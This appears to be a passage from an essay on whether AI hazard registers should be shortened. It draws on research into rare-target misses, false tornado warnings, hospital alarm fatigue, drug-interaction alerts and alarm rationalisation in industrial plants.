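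Other causes of missed targets could affect readers too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attributed the misses to drifting attention, which also happens to people reading registers. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They found that when targets became rare, there was no reliable change in sensitivity, or how well people can tell a target from everything else. But people's criterion, or how much evidence they want before they answer "yes", shifted strongly towards "no", by 1.8 standard deviations. The true shift is probably smaller, because the less precise studies reported the largest effects, which can happen when weaker results go unpublished. A reviewer who has just rejected forty bad entries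 might likewise want more evidence before accepting the next one.

Training does not seem to prevent this. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides the most realistic evidence. Over nine months, the researchers secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. With these included, about 1% of the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a laboratory, knowing that they were in a study in which cancer was common, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that prevalence was not the only difference between the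 two settings. But lack of motivation is unlikely to explain why the radiologists did worse when they believed that the patients were real.

Sound entries are not as rare in most registers as disease is in a screening clinic. They made up a quarter of the invented register in the previous section, whereas most research on rare targets uses a prevalence of 2% to 5%. The effect should matter more when people screen raw candidates for a list, because fewer of those are real hazards. The earlier example, with 20 real hazards among 1,000 candidates, assumed that reviewers recognise 90% of real hazards however rare they are. If rarity instead makes reviewers stricter, so that they miss 30% of the real hazards and wrongly accept only 5% of the other candidates, they will flag 14 real hazards and 49 false ones. Precision rises from 16% to 22%, but the list now lacks six real hazards instead of two.

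Readers may also miss an unusual hazard on a list where most entries are sound. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Someone who has read two hundred sound entries about bias and privacy may be slow to recognise a hazard that arises when trading agents collude.

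Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they broadened a category as examples of it became rarer. If hazard reviewers did the same, they would start to call moderate hazards serious once serious ones became scarce, and the list would grow. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards "no" in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right, which reviewers of hazard lists seldom do. These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger in a hazard review, where people judge written arguments rather than pictures.

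The problem is hard to train away. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and working in pairs, and only one helped. That remedy was to insert short runs of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely add known cases to the normal workload to measure how many their staff miss. The owners of a hazard list could similarly mix hazards already known to be real into the candidate entries. If reviewers reject four out of ten of these, they are probably also rejecting some real hazards that have not yet been confirmed.

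### Whether false warnings stop people from responding

The most familiar argument against a long list of warnings is that false alarms lead people to ignore real ones, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The evidence for this argument is less settled than the evidence for the others. Much of the research concerns tornadoes, because about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms.

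The strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from casualty records. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. They also conclude that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms, because the gains and losses would roughly cancel out. The editor of a hazard list faces a similar trade-off between including more real hazards and keeping out weak entries.

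In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of severe weather, what they had done when they heard the warning, which casualty records don't show. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether residents took protective action, which fits the casualty figures. Strangely, it did not predict how common residents thought false alarms were. Either people respond to a record they can't describe, or counties with many false alarms differ in some other way that affects behaviour.

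In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to act. However, the study had little chance of detecting differences between good and bad warning records, because the average false-alarm ratio was about 88% and around 30% of the participants lived in counties where every recorded warning had been false.

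Other research is mixed. Trainor and colleagues report that most older studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no cry-wolf effect. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment in which lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly improve people's response to winter weather warnings. They also cite a study by Ripberger and others in which false alarms reduced trust in the National Weather Service and made people less willing to respond to future tornadoes. Missed tornadoes had the same effect, which is a point in favour of long lists, because readers who discover that a register left out a real hazard may stop trusting it too.

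Tornado warnings are an imperfect comparison for hazard entries. Sheltering for half an hour is a small disruption, and residents can often see the storm that prompted the warning, even if no tornado forms. A team that spends two weeks checking whether a spam filter resists being switched off loses far more time and sees no comparable sign of danger, so its members may be less forgiving of a false alarm than the residents of Alabama. They also deal with hazards as part of their job, which makes them more like hospital staff surrounded by alarms than residents who hear a siren a few times a year. Because the evidence is so divided, the weather research alone is not enough to justify a shorter list.

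### Whether one worry displaces another

Critics often argue that talk of human extinction from AI distracts people from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. If they are right, a speculative entry could do damage even when every reader understands it correctly.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, on whether reading about catastrophic risks from AI reduces concern about immediate harms. Some participants read five news headlines about catastrophic risks, each with a short introduction. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophic headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point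 scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which remained the bigger worry.

One result came close to supporting the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. The third, larger experiment found no significant change. In the first experiment, catastrophic headlines made people slightly more likely to think that AI could cause immediate harms, so worry about one danger may have increased worry about another.

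A commentary on LessWrong, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is a fair reading for the worries of individual members of the public, at least after a few headlines. But a safety team can't assign a full-time engineer to every danger the way a person can rate every danger a ten on a questionnaire. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), which is mostly sceptical of the distraction argument, accepts that some distraction could occur if people discuss only abstract future systems and explicitly play down current harms. An editor can avoid both without removing any entries about the future.

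Research on other dangers has had similar results. Some psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new threat leaves less concern for an old one. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents before and during the pandemic, in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little evidence that they had become less concerned about climate change. Respondents considered it a bigger threat than the virus. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's worries, cites studies in which worry about climate change, online discussion of it and attention to news about it fell during the pandemic. The review calls the evidence for a finite pool mixed.

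Attention may well be scarcer than worry. A person can worry about the climate for years without reading about it, but can't read two articles at once. Trained reviewers have the same limit, however worried they are. If they have two hours to review a register of 240 entries, they can spend 30 seconds on each. Cutting the register to its 60 sound entries would give them two minutes for each. A company could test whether the extra time improves their decisions by giving two groups of reviewers the same serious hazards, one group in a short register and the other in a long one, and comparing the problems they find.

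## What hospitals learned from too many alarms and alerts

Hospitals are the closest thing to a workplace test of these ideas. Researchers have filmed nurses as alarms sounded, and hospitals have tried switching alarms off. A nurse may hear more than a hundred alarms in a shift, and in some hospitals doctors dismiss nine out of ten drug-interaction warnings. Most alarms need no action, and some hospitals have removed more than half of theirs. It is less certain that excess alarms slow people down, or that removing them is safe, because few studies measured harm to patients.

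### How a monitor alarm arises

A bedside monitor tracks vital signs such as heart rate, breathing rate and the oxygen level in the blood, and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) describes the settings in the emergency departments of three Swedish hospitals. An oxygen saturation between 80% and 90% sets off a low-severity alarm, and a stopped heart sets off a high-severity one. A third kind, the technical alarm, means the monitor can't get a reading, often because an electrode has come loose. Technical alarms made up 85% of the 396,011 alarms the three departments recorded in two months.

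Vital-sign alarms can be useless for two reasons. Some are false, as when a patient rolls over and the sensor slips, so the monitor shows low oxygen in someone who is breathing normally. Others are accurate but need no action, as when crying raises a toddler's heart rate above the alarm limit. A hazard list can likewise contain false entries and accurate entries that need no action.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, measured both problems at a children's hospital. They recorded 210 hours of video of 40 children and their 36 nurses, with up to six cameras in a room. Research assistants judged each alarm, and a doctor checked their judgments. An alarm counted as valid if it described the child's condition correctly. A valid alarm also counted as actionable if staff treated the child or consulted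 a colleague at the bedside, or should have done so.

| Alarm | Intensive care, valid | Intensive care, actionable | Ward, valid | Ward, actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen level | 82.7% | 38.6% | 24.4% | 1.9% |
| Heart rate | 95.4% | 1.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Breathing rate | 80.8% | 13.5% | 48.1% | 1.0% |
| All alarms about vital signs | 75.6% | 12.9% | 38.9% | 1.0% |

The heart-rate alarms in intensive care were right 95% of the time but needed action only 1% of the time, so a perfect sensor would have removed very few of them. Yet most of the 69 publications on alarm software reviewed in *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (2022) aimed to prevent technically false alarms. The owners of a hazard list could make the same mistake by checking that every entry is true without asking what anyone would do about it.

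The oxygen alarms needed action far more often in intensive care (nearly two in five) than on the ward (one in fifty). A hospital that removed them everywhere based on the ward figures alone would lose its most useful alarm for the sickest children.

### How definitions change the count

Paine and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, collected results from 24 observational studies. The share of actionable alarms varied widely:

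| Setting | Actionable alarms |
|---|---|
| Adult intensive care | under 1% to 26% |
| Adult wards | 20% to 36% |
| Children's intensive care | 3% to 13% |
| Children's ward (one study) | 1% |

Some of the variation comes from differences in patients and equipment, and some comes from differences in how studies define an actionable alarm. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* summarises the international standard for medical alarms, under which an alarm is actionable if staff would be expected to intervene within a set time to prevent the patient from getting worse. A researcher who counts an alarm as actionable only if staff acted on it will record every alarm for a missed emergency as non-actionable. Bonafide and colleagues avoided this by also counting alarms that staff should have acted on.

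Most of the studies in a review of 12 intensive-care studies found that between 5% and 13% of alarms were clinically relevant, according to *AJCC Article* (2018), a summary from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses. Halley Ruppel, who co-wrote the review, wants a broader definition of relevance. Nurses may use alarms to follow changes in a patient's condition, so an alarm can be informative even if nobody has to act on it at once. A hazard entry can be useful in the same way. "Users trust the chatbot more than they should" may have no task attached to it in a register, yet it might lead a reviewer to give a higher rating to an entry about wrong medical advice. An auditor should check whether other entries depend on such an entry before labeling it "not actionable".

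### Whether surplus alarms slow nurses down

Bonafide and colleagues timed how long nurses took to enter or look into a child's room after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. They compared those times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same child's equipment in the previous two hours. The modelled response time roughly doubled on the ward and tripled in intensive care from the group with the fewest non-actionable alarms to the group with the most.

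| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled response | Ward, modelled response | Ward, observed median | Ward, time to answer 75% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

The last two columns, however, show that the ward's median response was slightly faster after 80 or more alarms than after fewer than 30, while the slowest quarter of responses became slower, taking nearly an hour or longer. The group with 80 or more contains only 58 alarms, and the difference between the middle and highest groups was not statistically significant in either unit. The pattern is still relevant to a register's owners, because an average review time could look acceptable while a few entries go unread for months.

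The study could not show that the alarms caused the delays. It had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. A nurse who has just checked a child with a loose sensor has a good reason to finish another task before going back. The nurses also knew about the cameras, and four of the 36 said they responded faster because of them.

The same team then ran a larger study on one unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, with 100 children, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) summarizes the results. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, or about one in 235, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. This time, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not predict how fast nurses responded. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric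 monitor alarms* reports the researchers' suggestion that fatigue built up over a long period may matter more than recent exposure. That is possible, but they offered it to explain a null result, and it still needs to be tested.

Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, lists several other factors that did predict response times. Nurses were faster when they had only one patient, when no family member was in the room and when the alarm signalled a lethal heart rhythm. They became a little slower with each hour of a shift. Nurses with less than a year's experience were faster than their colleagues, which fits long-term fatigue but could also mean that new nurses are more cautious or can't yet tell which alarms matter.

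The average response to an actionable alarm took less than a minute. The researchers conclude that nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would be important. If so, responding slowly to the other alarms may be sensible, since a nurse who ran to every alarm would neglect other patients. But fifty alarms are too few to show how often nurses misjudge one, and even a rare mistake could be fatal.

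Two other results suggest that the total number of alarms matters more than how many are false. Paine and colleagues describe a study of adults on a ward, by Voepel-Lewis and others, in which nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to those with the fewest. Exposure to false alarms made no detectable difference. In the Swedish emergency departments, staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. At the rates Johansson and colleagues estimated, another 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the high-severity figure and about 21 seconds to the low-severity one. Staff under pressure seem to keep responding quickly to the alarms marked as most serious. However, confirming an alarm can mean just pressing a button, and the researchers could not tell which alarms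 were false or whether any patient came to harm.

Researchers still disagree about what alarm fatigue is. In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition and 27 ways of measuring it, 16 of them questionnaires or scales. A nurse who reports feeling worn out by alarms may still respond to them quickly. In 2016, Paine and colleagues found only two studies that compared exposure to alarms with response times, and called the evidence for alarm fatigue "emerging". The larger video study has since weakened the case for a short-term effect.

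### What happened when hospitals removed alarms

In the best-known example, Boston Medical Center changed the default alarm settings on a 24-bed cardiac unit. Staff widened the limits, changed alarm levels and dropped many low-level alarms that did not need an immediate response. Whalen and others published the results in 2014. The unit went from 88,000 alarms a week to 10,000, or from one every seven seconds to one a minute, according to Fox News' *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue*. When the hospital extended the changes to all its medical and surgical units, the weekly total fell 60%, from 1 million to 400,000. The drop on the first unit was 89%, so other hospitals should not expect to match the pilot.

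The next table compares this with four other efforts. The last row comes from *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a recent review of work in intensive care. The other results on patients come from Paine and colleagues.

| Change | Alarms | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| New default settings, Boston cardiac unit | 88,000 a week, then 10,000 | No increase in adverse events |
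| Several changes at once, children's ward | 180 per patient per day, then 40 | No missed deterioration |
| Oxygen monitoring for every patient, with wide limits and delays, adult ward | 4 per patient per day afterwards, no earlier count | Rescue events fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges |
| Lower oxygen limit (85%, not 90%), recovery room | 61% fewer | More than a minute of low oxygen in 6%, compared with 2% |
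| Heart-rate and breathing limits adjusted by 15% | 43% fewer non-actionable alarms | No loss of safety reported |

The recovery-room study is the strongest evidence in the table because it was a randomised trial, and it is the only study there that found a drawback to reducing alarms. With the standard limit of 90%, staff learned of a falling oxygen level sooner and could correct it before it lasted a minute. The lower limit removed many unnecessary alarms but also some of that early warning. A minute of low oxygen does not necessarily injure a patient, but the trial shows that an alarm can be useful even if most alarms of its kind are not.

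A finding of "no increase in adverse events" gives limited reassurance, because serious events are rare on any single unit. Suppose a unit has five cardiac arrests in the six months before a change and five in the six months after. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.23 to 4.3, so the true rate could have quadrupled without the hospital noticing. Before-and-after comparisons also can't separate the effect of the new settings from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, such as staffing or the mix of patients. Paine and colleagues judged that four of the eight intervention studies they found had a lower risk of bias, and Boston's was not one of those four. They called wider limits, delays and better electrodes "promising but still unproven".

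A delay gives a reading time to return to normal before the alarm sounds. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. A 30-second delay would have silenced almost all of those, but staff would also have heard about every real emergency 30 seconds later. The recovery-room researchers calculated that a 15-second delay would have reduced alarms in their trial about as much as the lower limit did, but warned that it could postpone the detection of a sudden, severe drop in oxygen.

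On the adult ward in the table, the hospital began monitoring every patient's oxygen but set the limits wide enough to produce only four alarms per patient per day. Rescue events and transfers to intensive care both fell. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a hazard list with wide coverage but without constant interruptions, although the hospital changed several things at once and the study can't show which of them helped.

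Hospitals can also monitor fewer people. Cleveland Clinic wrote standard criteria for deciding which patients needed heart monitoring and had trained technicians watch them from another site. In the first 13 months, this reduced unimportant alarms without an increase in cardiac arrests, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized cardiac telemetry monitoring slashes alarm fatigue saves lives*. Written criteria help because staff find it easier to start monitoring a patient than to stop. A doctor in the Swedish study said it was easy to have patients monitored but that it was "a more active decision to remove it". Deleting an entry from a hazard list also takes an active decision, and the person who makes it will have to explain it if something goes wrong.

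Newer trials have mostly studied staff rather than patients. Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, compared 62 intensive-care nurses who were reminded about managing alarms with 53 who were not, using observations of their work and a fatigue questionnaire. *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue*, a before-and-after trial with anaesthesia staff at one hospital, found that fatigue improved and concluded that future work needs to measure patient outcomes too. Paine and colleagues asked for more attention to unintended consequences ten years ago, and this is still the main gap.

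### Warnings about drug interactions

Drug-interaction warnings resemble a hazard list more closely than alarms do. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software checks a database for interactions with the patient's other drugs. If it finds one, a warning interrupts the doctor, who can change the prescription or override the warning. Each database entry is a written claim that two drugs together could cause a particular harm, and somebody had to decide to include it, usually without knowing the patient.

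Doctors override most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 56% and 96% of drug interaction alerts. Reviewers later judged anywhere from none to 95% of the overrides appropriate. Reviewers within each study agreed closely, so careless rating doesn't explain the range. The studies covered different hospitals, software and standards for what counts as appropriate, so we can learn little from an override rate alone about whether the doctors or the warnings were at fault.

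A doctor who overrides a warning may still act on it. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that doctors at a Saudi hospital had overridden 92% of 7,098 warnings. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If they did so, about 60% of the overrides led to a precaution, but some doctors may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest. Entries in a register are similarly ambiguous when the owner marks them "accepted" or "monitoring", because neither word shows whether anyone did anything.

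Removing weak warnings in advance only partly solves the problem. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened their warnings to minimize unimportant ones. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 warnings over three years, a high share for this field. The researchers reviewed eight random overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often, and judged 338 of the 496 appropriate (68%). The other 158 exposed patients to dangers including sharp falls in blood pressure (45 overrides), a potentially fatal drug reaction called serotonin syndrome (34), and heart damage (26). The share of inappropriate overrides may differ among prescribers who override warnings less often. Even a screened list can contain many warnings that people are right to dismiss, along with others whose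 dismissal endangers patients.

### Deciding which warnings should interrupt

In 2010, a US government health-technology office commissioned work on which drug interactions are serious enough to interrupt every doctor with an alert. Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues reviewed 20 years of research and put the results to a panel of people from universities, hospitals, regulators and the companies that sell drug databases (*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, 2013). The panel settled on five main criteria, divided into 24 smaller ones. The right-hand column below adapts them to hazard entries.

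| Criterion | What the panel considered | Question for a hazard entry |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Chance of death or serious illness, and whether the suggested action would prevent it | How bad is the harm, and can anyone prevent it? |
| Probability | How likely the reaction is, given the dose, timing and length of treatment | How likely is the harm when people use this system as they actually do? |
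| Clinical implications | How much work the precaution takes, and whether doctors are likely to know about it | What would the owner have to do, and would they do it without the entry? |
| Patient characteristics | Age, sex, other illnesses, other drugs, diet | Which users and settings does it apply to? |
| Evidence | Amount and quality of research, and biological plausibility | Has anyone observed the harm, or is there a credible path to it? |

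Severity is only one of the five criteria, and it depends partly on whether the suggested action would work. One panellist also argued that doctors should tolerate less risk from a drug combination when they can easily prescribe something else. By that reasoning, a moderate hazard that is easy to fix could deserve a more prominent place on a register than its severity alone would justify. The evidence criterion includes biological plausibility, so an interaction can qualify without a record of injured patients. A similar rule would help keep premature hazards on the list when spurious ones are removed.

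The resulting list had 15 interactions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interactions for use in electronic health records* (2014). Commercial databases are much longer, but many of the 15 interactions are broad. Written out drug by drug, they become 360 pairs involving 86 drugs, according to *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank*. A hazard list can get shorter in the same way if its editor replaces 24 specific entries with one broad heading, but the people who check each case still do as much work as before.

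Phansalkar and others also looked for drug interactions whose warnings should not interrupt anyone. They started with 4,077 drug pairs that had produced 158,794 warnings in six months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Many EHR drug alerts need not be intrusive*. They took the warnings doctors overrode most often as candidates, and a panel of experts then judged each one and agreed on 33 low-priority interactions. Hospitals that automatically deleted whatever doctors overrode would also have lost the warnings about serotonin syndrome.

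Many interactions fall between the two lists. InformationWeek's *Medication Alert Fatigue Is Curable* describes the three tiers that software typically uses to handle them. For the most dangerous combinations, the doctor has to cancel the order or stop one of the drugs. For moderately serious ones, the doctor has to give a reason for overriding the warning. Minor warnings appear on the screen without interrupting the doctor. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Medication Alerts* recommends that hospitals keep reviewing frequently overridden warnings and consider removing, editing or demoting them. It also suggests giving staff a way to report unnecessary warnings.

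Agreement on a short list did not make hospitals' practice uniform. McEvoy, Sittig and colleagues (2016), in *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records*, concluded that warnings were still not standardised and that hospitals needed better lists. Many systems also let doctors dismiss high-priority warnings easily, and doctors often did. Local panels have continued to downgrade many warnings. At one medical centre, experts lowered the severity of 99 of the 201 most frequent interaction warnings, according to Parke, Santiago and colleagues (2015) in *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels*. These studies cover how hospitals use the lists and how many warnings doctors see, so they don't establish whether a short list reduces injuries.

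Experts also disagree about what belongs on such a list. Phansalkar and colleagues found that databases overlap little in the interactions they classify as important, and that specialists within one hospital may disagree too. Another US panel chose 25 interactions for drugs dispensed by community pharmacies. *Countrywide prevalence of critical drug interactions in Hungarian outpatients*, which drew on that list, notes that no generally accepted collection of high-risk interactions exists. Concern about liability also makes pruning harder, and AHRQ PSNet mentions it as one reason for slow progress. A database company can be blamed for a missing warning, whereas the time lost to an unnecessary one is spread over thousands of doctors.

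Some researchers prefer to make a warning more selective instead of simply keeping or deleting it. In *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021) developed rules that use information from the patient's record. For two drugs that both raise potassium, for example, software could check the latest blood test and interrupt the doctor only if the level was already high or hadn't been measured. The interaction stays in the database, but doctors don't see the warning when their patients aren't at risk. This requires accurate, up-to-date patient records, and Phansalkar's panel noted that database companies often have no access to them.

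### How a hazard entry differs from an alarm

A hazard entry is like an alarm setting, and each reading of the entry is like one sound. The Boston hospital removed 78,000 sounds a week from one unit by changing its alarm settings. A reviewer who goes through a register of 240 entries four times a year reads 960 entries, fewer than the number of alarms that used to sound in the unit every two hours. Someone who reads a document every three months may well not become numb to it the way nurses become numb to constant beeping. Surplus entries resemble surplus alarms most directly in the time they take and the work they displace.

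Nurses also get faster feedback than the readers of a register. They can look at the patient and know within minutes whether an alarm mattered, and after thousands of alarms they can become good at guessing. Someone who dismisses an entry about doctors gradually losing skill may wait years to find out whether that was a mistake. Readers therefore have less chance to learn which entries they can safely skip, and the register's editor has no equivalent of an override log with 158,794 warnings. Engineers who run industrial plants have both alarm logs and formal rules for deciding whether an alarm should exist.

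Removing an alarm usually leaves some protection in place. The monitor still displays the oxygen level, a lower limit may still trigger an alarm, and a nurse still visits the room. But if an editor deletes the only mention of a hazard, nothing may remain to remind anyone to check for it. Drug databases are a better model for hazard lists, because they can keep a drug interaction on record without interrupting every prescription. An AI company could keep "someone clones a customer's voice" in its catalogue and add it to the release checklist only for products that generate audio.

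## How process plants decide which alarms to keep

Refinery operators watch hundreds of temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels on a few screens. As with a bedside monitor, software sounds an alarm when a reading crosses its limit, which plants call the set point. Engineers can add alarms easily, so many plants ended up with more than anyone could answer in an emergency. After a series of accidents, the industry agreed on rules for which alarms should exist, when operators may silence them and how to delete them. The rules are meant for problems that someone has to act on within minutes. AI hazards are seldom that urgent, but much of the procedure still works for them.

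### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, around 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. A valve that should have let liquid out of a distillation column was shut, although the control system showed it as open, so the column kept filling. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

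Each alarm reported one symptom. The operators needed to compare how much liquid was entering the column with how much was leaving, but no screen showed an overview of the process. They would have had to make this comparison from separate readings while acknowledging an alarm every few seconds.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated the accident. Its summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists several causes besides the alarms. The company had maintained its equipment and instruments poorly, and had modified the plant without assessing the possible effects. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. A shorter alarm list might have given the operators time to discover that the valve was shut, though it would not have opened the valve.

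### What counts as an alarm

Three documents now guide most of this work. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, whose members own and run industrial plants. It first appeared in 1999, according to PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024), and is in its fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The American standard is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), usually called ISA-18.2. The international standard is IEC 62682, whose second edition is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). Regulators also use these documents; for example, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists an earlier edition of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice.

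ISA-18.2 has a strict test for what may be an alarm. *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9* (2019), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, summarises the test. An alarm must be directed to the operator, indicate a malfunction or an abnormal condition, and require a timely response. A message can therefore be true and important without being an alarm if nobody in the control room has to act on it soon. EEMUA has separate categories for alerts, events and prompts, so a plant can stop treating a message as an alarm and still keep it in its systems.

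The standards also have targets for how many alarms one operator should receive. In ISA-18.2, an average of about 6 an hour is acceptable, and about 12 is the most a person can manage over a long period. More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes is an alarm flood, and the target is for floods to take up less than 1% of the time. The suggested spread of priorities is about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high. If half the alarms were high priority, the label wouldn't help an operator decide what to deal with first.

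These numbers are professional conventions, and the real limit varies with the plant and the person. EEMUA grades alarm rates more finely for the period after a major upset. According to its guidance, quoted in the CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), 20 to 100 alarms in 10 minutes is "hard to cope with", and above 100 the operator will very likely stop using the alarm system.

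### Reviewing the alarms one by one

Engineers call the review that applies this test alarm rationalisation. It usually goes like this:

1. The plant writes an alarm philosophy, a document that defines an alarm and explains how to set priorities.
2. A team that includes operators and engineers collects the list of existing alarms and the log of how often each one sounds.
3. For each alarm, the team records what could cause it, what would happen if everyone ignored it, what the operator should do and how much time there is to do it.
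4. The team checks whether another alarm already covers the same problem, and whether the alarm is useful in every state of the plant, such as start-up, normal running and shutdown.
5. Alarms that pass get a set point and a priority, based on how bad the consequence is and how soon it would arrive.
6. The team documents its reasons and sends the proposed changes for approval.

The table follows two invented alarms through the review.

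| | High level in a column | Pump due for service |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Outlet valve shut, or feed too fast | The pump has run for 4,000 hours |
| Consequence of ignoring it | Flammable liquid overflows towards a furnace | Bearings wear out sooner |
| Operator's action | Cut the feed | Tell the maintenance department |
| Time available | 12 minutes | Several weeks |
| Priority | High | None |
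| Decision | Keep | Remove, and send maintenance a work order automatically |

The plant keeps the column alarm because the operator can prevent the overflow and has time to do so. Suppose the level rises by 2.5 percentage points a minute at worst, and an operator needs five minutes to notice the alarm, understand it and cut the feed. An alarm at 70% leaves 12 minutes before the column is full. If the plant moved the set point to 90% to avoid unnecessary alarms, the operator would have only four minutes, which is too little time. A column that could fill from any sensible set point in three minutes would need an automatic shut-off instead.

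The pump alarm signals a real problem, but the operator can only pass the message on. CSB notes that ISA-18.2 gives this as an example of an alarm that could move to another system. Before deleting it, the team should make sure that the work order reaches maintenance, because otherwise the pump will be neglected.

### Removing, shelving and suppressing

A plant can also keep an alarm but hide it temporarily. An operator who is tired of a repeating alarm can shelve it, which takes it off the active list for a limited time. Engineers can set rules in the software that hide an alarm when it would be useless, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that someone has deliberately stopped. The standards use "suppression" for any way of hiding an active alarm, including shelving, but shelving and rule-based hiding need different approval.

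| Change | Who approves it | How the alarm returns |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The plant, through a formal review of the change | Someone has to add it again |
| Shelving | The operator, within limits set beforehand | By itself, when the time runs out |
| Automatic suppression | Engineers and managers, who review the rule before anyone uses it | By itself, when the conditions end |

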